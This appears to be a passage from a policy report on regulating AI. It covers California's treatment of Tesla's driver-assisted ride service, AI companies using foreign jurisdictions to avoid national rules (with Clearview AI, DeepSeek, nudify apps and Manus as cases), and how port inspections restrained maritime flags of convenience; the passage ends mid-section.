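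Tesla's service, which it calls Robotaxi, opened in the San Francisco Bay Area that July. Tesla (2025) told the commission that the service had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, and that the driver had switched on FSD at some point in almost all of them. Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said on a podcast in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". According to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, Tsen compared it to an Uber driver who happens to use FSD.

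The classification determines how much the commission learns about the rides.

| What the company reports | Autonomous permit holder, such as Waymo | Tesla's charter service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time, place and mileage of trips | Yes | No |
| Stoppages of more than two minutes, or that need remote help | Yes | No |
| Date, place and type of each collision, and any citation, to the CPUC | Yes | No, unless the CPUC asks |
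| Serious crashes, to the federal road safety agency | Yes | Yes |

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis and competes with Tesla, asked the commission to extend its quarterly reports to Level 2 services. Tesla (2025) replied that this would confuse two different technologies, give the commission large amounts of data of little value and discourage carriers from using software that prevents crashes. It added that the commission could request data about a particular trip or incident at any time. The commission can do this only for incidents it already knows about, however, and stoppages seldom leave the kind of trace that a crash does.

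The driver-assistance label may also let Tesla charge for rides. Under the DMV's testing rules, a company may carry members of the public in an autonomous test vehicle only if nobody pays. If the department decided that Tesla's cars were test vehicles, the company could not charge for rides until it qualified for a deployment permit, which requires much stronger evidence of safety.

Tesla describes similar services differently in Texas and California. In a February filing, Tesla (2026) said it had run "an autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, while its California cars were Level 2. The filing does not place the Austin service at Level 2, although EVXL reported that it did. The two services may really differ, since the Austin cars have more remote support and early rides there had an employee in the passenger seat rather than the driver's seat.

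### The ruling on Tesla's advertising

The DMV had more success challenging Tesla's advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

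California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. By then, Tesla had renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

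California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect. Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that this also steered owners towards FSD, which had just become a $99 monthly subscription.

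The ruling did not bring Tesla under the autonomous vehicle rules, and may have made that harder. The DMV won by showing that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still couldn't, which is also Tesla's reason for not needing a permit. A company in this position can't easily defend both its advertising and its lack of a permit, but it can choose which to give up, and changing a product's name is much less of a burden than reporting every trip.

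Tesla also used the advertising laws to defend the name of its ride service. Waymo wanted the commission to stop Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". In the February filing, Tesla argued that this rule would be redundant because the DMV could already act against misleading claims.

### Does the designer's intention count?

In 2016, Smith distinguished Uber from Tesla because Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla's customers mostly just wanted to go somewhere. By 2022, Smith thought the difference had largely disappeared. Tesla was using the words "full self-driving". It had given a trial version to selected customers and told them to watch it closely because it might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". Musk had said the company needed a public trial because it could not test every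 situation internally.

In the Robohub article, Smith distinguishes between a system's functional level, which is what its developer thinks it can do now, and its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally at Level 2, as Tesla said, but Tesla was developing it into a higher-level system and using customers as test drivers. Smith concludes that California's testing rules applied.

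Tesla responds that the legal test is who is driving. The statute excludes driver-assistance systems that can't drive without a human's active control or monitoring, and Tesla's drivers are legally responsible for every trip. Tesla says it trains them in the classroom and on the road, then audits them. FSD warns inattentive drivers and shuts off for the rest of the trip if they don't respond, a safeguard Uber's Volvos lacked. Tesla also points to 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections because too many had requested remote help at once, while Tesla's cars, which had human drivers, completed all their rides.

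The power cut is decent evidence that the human matters, and Tesla's safety statistics are weaker evidence. Tesla reports one crash per 6.36 million miles for drivers using its technology, against about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers generally, but the two groups drive different cars in different places, and the figures may not count the same crashes. Federal investigators are also examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD failed to warn drivers that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. Without a warning, safety depends on a driver who may have stopped watching the road.

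The ride service is in one way closer to Uber's 2016 operation than to the customers Smith wrote about, because Tesla chooses the drivers and runs the fleet. But it also takes paying passengers where they want to go, so it isn't purely a test.

The DMV has since moved towards Smith's view. Its new rules, finalised on 28 April 2026, no longer define an autonomous vehicle only by its capabilities. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also includes a vehicle "designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above, and provides that a person monitoring a test vehicle does not change its status. That directly rules out Uber's argument. The department may also classify a vehicle using any relevant information, including media reports, so it could use a chief executive's promises as evidence against the company's letters.

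Two smaller changes to the rules also help. The early version explained in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) limited test vehicles to those operated "solely by the manufacturer", which might have excluded customers' cars. The final text drops this limit. The rules also adopt a newer edition of the SAE standard. Smith noted that, under newer editions, it is incorrect to classify an automated feature as driver assistance just because testing it requires a supervising driver.

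But the definition also still requires that the vehicle be "capable of operating" without a human's control or monitoring, and the department can't rewrite the statute, which mentions capability but not goals. Tesla would probably argue in court that the DMV had exceeded its powers. The department has shown no public sign of trying to apply the new definition to Tesla. The commission has not settled the matter either. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers airports, exemptions and purpose-built vehicles, but leaves out Level 2 services. EVXL predicted in March that Tesla would have no autonomous permit from the commission by the end of the year, and Tesla apparently still had none in early December.

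### The Cybercab

Tesla can't use the driver-assistance label for the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, because nobody on board could take over. In California, Tesla would need permits from the DMV and the CPUC to carry passengers in it. The company instead began offering Cybercab rides in Austin in early September 2026. AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that by mid-November it was also selling the car to some buyers.

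Tesla's Cybercab depends on a different declaration, that the car meets federal safety standards. American carmakers certify this for themselves, and many of the standards assume a human driver. A company whose car does not comply can apply for an exemption, but may then deploy only 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's head of engineering has said that this cap will not apply to the Cybercab. Hours after the Austin launch, the federal road safety agency opened an audit of about 1,000 of the cars to find out how Tesla had decided that they complied, according to *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026).

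Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had already tried to certify a car without driving controls. It withdrew the claim after a federal investigation, then obtained an exemption about a year later. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Roy that Tesla might put many cars on the road under a "creative interpretation" that regulators would need years to overturn. Some Cybercabs have travelled outside the areas where Tesla is allowed to run them as taxis. In October one lost a door panel in a crash in Philadelphia, where Tesla has no robotaxi permit, according to Lambert (2026), *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash*. It is not known who was at fault.

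### The driver's role or the car's design

A rule that depends on the human's role has the advantage of following the present risk. A car with an attentive driver is safer than the same car without one, so it makes sense to regulate the two differently. But a company can meet such a rule by putting someone in the seat and declaring in writing that this person is in charge. The driver in Tempe was trained, paid and legally responsible, and was still looking at a phone. As with the recruiter who approves a ranking, the law would have to require a test of whether the person is really supervising.

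A rule based on the designers' intent applies earlier, while the system is still making the mistakes that testing is meant to find. But intent is harder to prove, and the rule can cover too many cars. Many carmakers hope that their motorway assistants will one day drive unaided, and few people would want every owner of such a car to count as a test driver. The rule also gives companies a reason to be less open about their plans, because a developer that never mentions autonomy could avoid the permit that a more candid competitor with the same software would need.

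Regulators can avoid part of this dispute by basing some duties on what the software does on the road. The federal crash-reporting order already covers both Level 2 and autonomous systems, though with different thresholds. Tesla therefore had to report three collisions involving its California ride service. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, another driver rear-ended the Tesla. California could likewise require trip and stoppage data from any paid service whose software does most of the steering, whether or not the person in the front seat counts as the driver.

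## Can an AI company escape a country's rules by operating from another?

An AI company can escape some of a country's rules by operating from another, but rarely the rules that apply to anyone serving customers in the first country. Uber escaped California's permit rules by trucking its cars to Arizona, because those rules applied only to cars on California's roads. An AI company can move without giving up its customers. The maker of the CV ranker could have its head office in one country, run its servers in a second and train the system in a third, while employers in a fourth use the rankings.

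### Four things that can move

| What moves | Rules the company can leave behind | Rules that still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Its seat | Duties of companies established in the country | Market-access rules, which bind every seller |
| Its computers | Rules on data centres and on where data is stored | Market-access rules; export controls on chips |
| The training run | Laws on the act of training, such as copyright | Conditions for selling the finished model |
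| The place where people use the output | Nearly all rules on products and services | Rules on collecting data about the country's residents |

A company that moves abroad must still follow the EU's AI Act if it places AI systems on the EU market, though the Act becomes harder to enforce against it. An authority can seize a local company's bank account and question its managers, but it needs help from a foreign court to do either abroad. The Act therefore requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

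Since the early internet, companies have tried to use the location of their servers to avoid local laws. Yew and colleagues describe a case in which Google, sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, argued that the law did not apply because the conduct took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, pointing out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address.

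Moving the training run works better, because training happens in a particular place and copyright law is mostly territorial. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training had taken place in the UK. That November, the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, holding that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty then got permission to appeal.

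The AI Act tries to prevent this by setting a condition for selling models in the EU. Providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Recital 106 extends this requirement to models trained elsewhere. But Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. If it doesn't, a company could have the required policy even though the law never applied to its training.

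A company that stops offering its system for use in a country has normally left that market, which is a lawful way to avoid the country's rules. The exception is a company that takes something from the country without selling anything there, as Clearview AI does when it collects photographs.

### "Output used in the Union"

Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a Dublin employer sends its job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with an AI system on its own computers and emails back a shortlist. Nobody has sold or used the system in the EU, but the employer uses the shortlist there. According to Recital 22, which describes this kind of arrangement, the clause exists to prevent circumvention of the Act and to protect people in the EU.

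The clause covers the Indian contractor fairly clearly, but other cases are less clear, partly because Recital 22 is narrower than Article 2. The article applies if the output "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. A consultancy in Toronto might use an AI system to write a report for a Canadian client, who forwards it to a colleague in Paris. Read literally, the article covers the consultancy, even though it had no idea the report would leave Canada. The consultancy would be exempt under the recital, and a court would probably prefer that result, but recitals don't override articles.

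Yew and colleagues focus more on companies that intend to reach Europe and want to hide the connection. They describe two kinds of "wrapper" around an AI system. In the human version, the contractor's own recruiters in India look at the ranking and send Dublin their own shortlist. The contractor can then argue that Dublin uses a human decision, not an AI system's output. In the software version, several AI models outside the EU label the speech, images and sound in a video. A conventional program then merges the labels into one tag, and only this tag reaches European users.

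Neither argument looks very strong. Recital 22 states an aim of preventing circumvention, and when SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much the score actually influenced it. If the Indian recruiters almost always forward the ranker's top ten, a court could easily decide that Dublin is using the ranker's output. Proving that they do would be harder, because the evidence is on computers in India. The software wrapper has the additional problem that a regulator could call the models and the merging program one system just as reasonably as a company could call them separate systems.

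The clause also depends on where someone uses the output, which may not be where the affected person lives. If a New York employer uses an AI system to rank an applicant living in Cork for a job in New York, the employer uses the output in New York. The applicant is in the EU and may miss out on the job because of the ranking. The recital's second purpose therefore supports covering this case, but the article's wording does not.

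### Comply, evade or withdraw

Whether a move abroad pays depends on how the country responds. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model this as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. A government decides whether to regulate AI.
2. If it does, each company complies or evades, for instance by serving the country from a place with lighter rules.
3. If a company evades, the government tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to foreign conduct with effects at home.
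4. The company may then withdraw from the market.

Within one country, the interaction between a government and AI companies can end in four ways. The government may choose not to regulate, because the harm seems small, enforcement is expensive or industry has captured the regulator. Companies then operate freely and citizens bear the risk. If the government does regulate, companies may comply by adapting their products to local rules. Some may comply while others evade the rules, which keeps unlawful products on sale and exposes the compliant companies to unfair competition. Finally, companies may leave the country. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google, which left China rather than censor its search results.

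A company deciding at the second step has to guess what the government will do at the third. Suppose it earns €10 million a year in a country and compliance would cost €3 million. If the government blocks evaders, the company loses the whole €10 million. Ignoring fines, the company expects to earn more by evading than by complying if it thinks the chance of a block is below 30%. If compliance costs more than €10 million, the company will never comply, and the government can only choose between tolerating it and driving it out.

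A government can threaten only what a company has in the country. A company with an office, staff and bank accounts there can lose those as well as its sales. A company with only customers there can lose at most the profit from them, and one with no customers or operations there has nothing at stake.

Lancieri and colleagues again see four possible outcomes between countries. Many countries might keep their own regimes and tolerate some arbitrage. They might harmonise their rules, as competition authorities partly did for mergers because one country's veto could block an international deal. One large market might set the standard for everyone, which scholars call the Brussels effect, as when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or each country might insist on full control, forcing companies to build separate products or leave some markets.

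In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues thought a worldwide Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected countries to assert their independence in areas such as computing and training data, and to cooperate selectively with allies. The published article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), presents this as a trade-off for governments, because tolerating foreign rules leaves room for arbitrage and applying their own rules far beyond their borders adds to fragmentation.

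The model is stylised and assigns no probabilities to its outcomes. It also assumes that withdrawal protects a country's citizens, though they lose the product. That is true for a chatbot, but not for a product built from the citizens' own data.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is an American company that has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a person and receive matching photographs with links to where the photographs appeared. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data, although it had no office in the UK and no longer had customers there.

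The UK's version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview appealed, and the case has gone back and forth:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First-tier Tribunal | The Commissioner had no jurisdiction |
| October 2025 | Upper Tribunal | Largely reversed; the law can cover Clearview |
| October 2026 | Court of Appeal | Three-day hearing; apparently no judgment yet |

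*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three questions before the Court of Appeal, relying on written arguments from Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. If it does, Clearview loses; if only its customers do, the court must decide whether Clearview's processing "relates to" their monitoring. The third is whether serving foreign governments takes that processing outside the law.

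On the first question, Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, adds that Clearview believes an order to delete the data could end its business. This concern is understandable, since a photograph scraped from a website rarely comes with the nationality of the person in it.

The argument about foreign governments is the most relevant to arbitrage. A British regulator should not supervise another country's police, and Clearview argues that its own processing for those police should also be beyond the regulator's reach. Privacy International replies that only states can claim this protection, not their private suppliers. If Clearview won on this point, other companies could collect data about a country's residents and stay outside that country's data protection law by selling only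 to foreign governments.

Data protection authorities in the EU have had no such trouble over jurisdiction, but they haven't collected their fines against Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has apparently paid none of the total of almost €96 million. It responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

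Efforts to enforce the rules have therefore turned to Clearview's managers. The Dutch authority announced that it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who might face arrest if they travelled to Europe.

Courts in the United States have had more effect, because Clearview is based there. In 2022 the company settled a case under Illinois's biometric law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the country. In 2025 a federal judge approved a second settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. These settlements suggest that Clearview's business is within reach of the law, and that the company can ignore the European fines because it has nothing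 in Europe to lose.

### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they had used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

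The reply was legally weak because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU, even if those companies have no office in Italy. It was also a poor tactic, because a company that denies all jurisdiction gives the regulator little reason to negotiate.

The chatbot had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores before the order, although some people in Italy could still open the website. DeepSeek had also published its models for anyone to download, and the order could not undo that. An Italian company that ran a copy on its own machines would send nothing to China, so there was no reason for the order to cover it.

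In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered local privacy law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The app returned in April after the company changed its privacy policy. DeepSeek also later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which had opened a case because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. By January 2026 the authority had closed the case in return for binding commitments.

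In terms of Lancieri and colleagues' game, DeepSeek tried to evade the rules, regulators escalated, and DeepSeek then complied in at least some of its dealings. Unlike Clearview, it had millions of users to lose. Blocking a consumer service can work even if the company has no assets in the country.

### "Nudify" apps and their shell companies

Operators of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, have used foreign companies in a simpler way. They make it hard for regulators to find anyone to apply the law to, instead of claiming that the law does not apply.

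In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. The defendants included companies registered in several American states, the UK and Estonia, as well as unidentified people. By mid-2025, according to Chiu's office, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. One American company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business.

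ClothOff, one of the best known of these apps, has been harder to stop. The company behind it is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and journalists have traced the people who run it to Belarus. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. That same month a teenager in New Jersey, represented by a Yale Law School clinic, sued the company in federal court after a classmate used the app on a photograph of her taken when she was 14. Before such a case can proceed, the victim's lawyers have to deliver the papers to a company that may have only a mailing address.

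British regulators had more success with a company registered in the UK. In November 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined Itai Tech £50,000 for running a nudify site without proper age checks. The site had by then blocked visitors from the UK, but people there could get around the block by disguising their location, and anyone abroad could still use the site on photographs of British people.

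The EU's new ban on such systems is too recent to judge by its results. It will affect developers and general-purpose services that have a European business to protect. A €35 million fine is no more useful than a €35,000 one against an anonymous operator in Belarus, so authorities have to go after the companies the operator depends on, such as payment firms, advertisers and app stores.

### Does regulation drive developers away?

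These companies went on serving or affecting people from abroad. A different worry is that strict rules might drive developers out altogether, and the country would lose jobs, research, and some of its influence over the technology.

OpenAI has warned more than once that regulation could drive AI companies or their workers elsewhere. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

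The risk that AI companies will go abroad to escape regulation is most credible for computing. A chatbot works better if its servers are near its users, but a training run can last for months, and users won't notice whether the chips are in Virginia or the Gulf. If one country required licences for large training runs, a company could rent chips in another without moving any employees. The first country would then lose both the investment and its ability to monitor the training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) includes evasion, circumvention and "decoupling" among the risks of regulating AI through its hardware.

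The same work also gives reasons why computing power is harder to move out of reach than software. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it detectable. A few companies dominate the key steps in making the chips. Countries that host these companies can use export controls to regulate the chips abroad, but other countries get little help from this concentration.

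No large AI developer is known to have left the EU because of the AI Act, or California because of SB 53. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin soon after its warning and has since added others in the EU. Developers would have little reason to leave California over SB 53, since its definitions depend on the size of the training run and the company's revenue, not on where the company is headquartered.

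Companies have more often withheld or delayed products. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not offer its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Apple held back its AI features in the EU that year and released them there in 2025. Although European users lost access or had to wait, neither case is good evidence about the AI Act, because Apple blamed an EU competition law and Meta's main dispute was over using Europeans' posts for training.

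Counting departures may also be the wrong measure, because it misses founders who read the AI Act and start their companies in San Francisco instead of Berlin. Such founders certainly exist, but American investors, customers and salaries would attract many of them under any law, and nobody has convincingly separated these motives from the wish to avoid regulation.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the broader belief that a country must give up safety rules to win a technological race. Abiri argues that investment tends to flow towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that a lead gained by deregulating would not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems, for example, fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If every country weakens its rules to keep up with the others, all end up less safe.

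Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental law, and cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is relevant, but a steelworks is harder to move than a training run, so the effects of AI regulation may not be small. Abiri's argument is also mostly about whether deregulation makes a country safer, and it might not, even if some companies do leave.

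Companies have a reason to threaten to leave even if they don't intend to, because the threat can influence legislators. Legislators can't see a company's plans, and losing a large employer would be embarrassing, so even a 5% chance that it will leave may get their attention. OpenAI withdrew such a threat within days in 2023, which is a reason to discount the next one.

### Can a government stop a company from leaving?

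The government of a company's home country has powers that a foreign regulator lacks. China used them in 2026 against Manus, a start-up that makes a general-purpose AI agent. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

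Chinese authorities opened a review within weeks, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March they summoned two of the founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country, as Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times.

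On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus in a one-line statement and required the parties to withdraw. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* notes that the statement did not name Meta. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which suggests that China was looking past the Singapore company to the Chinese business behind it. This is a function-based test of nationality, but the Commission gave no reasons that would help another company predict the result in its own case.

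Meta and Manus complied. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some of the data users had generated since 29 December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On 8 October its parent company completed a funding round of more than US$500 million (S$639 million), led by the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). Manus had reportedly considered a joint venture incorporated in China that would prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong, according to the same article.

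Manus moved to get foreign money and customers, not to escape AI safety rules, and China stopped the sale with a law on foreign investment. But the case shows that a new registered address achieves little if the founders, engineers and technology remain within the old government's reach. Other founders seem to have drawn that conclusion. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese start-ups that had hoped to use Singapore as a base for raising foreign money. However, the travel ban worked only because the founders went to Beijing when summoned, and founders in future cases may refuse to go.

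The United States has not had to stop a leading AI company from emigrating. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by an AI safety organisation, argues that it easily could. To escape the American government's influence, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models, and the president could block most of this without asking Congress:

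- Moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so export rules can forbid it.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign interest, after declaring an unusual threat from abroad.
- Chip makers, cloud providers and banks that helped the company would risk penalties themselves.

Smuggling its chips abroad wouldn't help a leading developer, because it would need millions of them and smugglers usually move only a few thousand at a time. A company that left everything behind and started again abroad would lose its models, its American investors and access to nearly every large bank in the world. It would also struggle to buy new chips, because the government could put pressure on the manufacturers.

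Redwood Research concludes that these companies can't credibly threaten to leave the country over federal rules. That seems right for an open break with a hostile government. But the argument assumes that the government would want to stop a company from avoiding the rules, and a president who disliked Congress's AI rules might not. Smaller moves also remain possible. A company can train a model in a data centre abroad with the government's approval, and export law doesn't prevent it from moving from California to Texas. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where the leading companies' computing is located.

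The EU can't use any of this against American developers because they aren't based there. It can set conditions on access to its large market, but the developers can ask their own government for help. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to adopt lighter rules. If a company persuades the US government to get a foreign rule weakened, it doesn't need to move.

### Data embassies

A few countries have offered to host data centres where foreign law applies. Estonia opened the first "data embassy" in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. It keeps copies of essential government records there in case of an attack or disaster, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without permission. Bahrain went further with a 2018 law that allows data stored in its data centres by foreign customers to remain subject to the law of the customer's own country.

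Saudi Arabia proposed a version for AI in April 2025, when its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three tiers. In a "private hub", a foreign government would run a data centre for its own use, with privileges similar to an embassy's. In an "extended hub", a company would run the centre under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law would apply. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi provider would host a customer's data under the law of an approved foreign country, and Saudi authorities would help that country's courts enforce their orders. The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft at the end of that year.

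This could keep a company under its home country's oversight as easily as help it escape. If a German company trained a model in an extended hub under German law, it would have moved its computers without leaving German oversight. The virtual hub is more open to abuse, since a customer might be able to pick a country with weak rules and no connection to its business. That risk would depend largely on which countries Saudi Arabia approved and whether customers needed a real link to the country they chose. Even then, a hub could only change the law that governs the data centre. A company that sold the resulting model in the EU would still be placing it on the EU market.

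## How did port inspections restrain flags of convenience?

Port inspections restrained flags of convenience by letting countries check ships that came to trade against international standards, whatever flag they flew. An owner can change a ship's flag by filing papers, without altering the ship or even bringing it to the new country, but a ship carrying cargo to Rotterdam must still enter that port. Governments also tried to limit which ships a country could register, but this more direct remedy failed.

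### Why owners choose a foreign flag

The British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) explains that owners must register every merchant ship in a country. That country, the flag state, is primarily responsible for enforcing safety, pollution and labour rules on board. International conventions set minimum standards, but each flag state decides which conventions to ratify and how thoroughly to check its ships.

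Traditional registries mostly accept ships owned by the country's own nationals, while open registries also accept foreign owners. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger ships moved them to Panama's registry so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Most later owners had commercial reasons. *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a review by Butt, Johnson and colleagues for the conservation group WWF, lists low taxes and fees, quick registration, flexible rules on crews and lower running costs. Countries such as Norway and Denmark responded to the loss of ships by opening second, "international" registries with lighter rules.

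"Flag of convenience" is a term used by critics. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, defined it in 1974 as a flag from a country other than the one where the ship's real ownership and control lie. Safety isn't part of the definition, so the federation's 2011 list included Germany's second registry as well as North Korea's. Butt and colleagues object that this hides the difference between open registries that enforce the rules and those that don't.

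Three open registries now account for about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a set of statistics from the UN's trade body, puts total capacity at 2.5 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, with 447 million registered in Liberia, 350 million in Panama and 318 million in the Marshall Islands. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Greek owners controlled 397 million tonnes, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* reports that only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

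### The "genuine link"

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state. A 1958 convention had similar terms. Neither convention defined the link or gave other countries a way to enforce it. Under the 1982 text, a country that believes a flag state is neglecting a ship may report this to the flag state, which must then investigate the complaint.

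In 1986 a UN conference agreed on a more precise treaty, the Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. It would have required a flag state to ensure that its nationals shared in either owning or crewing its ships, and that the owner had a company or representative in the country. The treaty needed 40 states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, but only about 15 have joined. The countries with the most tonnage often earned fees from foreign owners, and many shipowning countries did not want to raise the running costs of their own companies' fleets.

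An international court got the chance to say what the link meant in the case of the *M/V Saiga*, a small tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested the ship in 1997, alleging smuggling. The *Saiga* flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in the Caribbean, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish, its charterer Swiss and its crew Ukrainian. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that there was no genuine link, so it did not have to recognise Saint Vincent's right to bring claims for the ship.

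The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999 and awarded Saint Vincent about $2.1 million. It held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds to challenge a registration. This reading protects crews, because if any coastal state could declare a foreign registration invalid, it could arrest a ship and leave the crew with no government to protect them. But it also meant that nobody outside the flag state could use the genuine link against a flag of convenience.

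A stricter treaty might not have achieved much either, because an owner can satisfy a local-ownership rule by setting up a local company, and a ship with a genuine link to its flag state can still have a rusty hull. The current effort is more modest. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) reports that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is developing voluntary guidelines on registration, partly to deal with fraudulent registries.

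### What happens when a ship enters port

A foreign ship in port is in the port state's territory, so the port state can inspect it without asking whether its registration is genuine. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) traces the modern system, called port state control, to a memorandum that eight North Sea states signed in The Hague in 1978. In March of that year, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. The spill increased pressure for a stronger agreement, and European governments signed the Paris memorandum in 1982. There are now nine such regional agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

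Countries organise port inspections by region because a port that is stricter than its neighbours may lose business to them. A shipowner can avoid strict inspections in Antwerp by sending the cargo to Rotterdam, but avoiding every port from Norway to Greece would mean giving up most of the European market.

The Paris system works roughly as follows:

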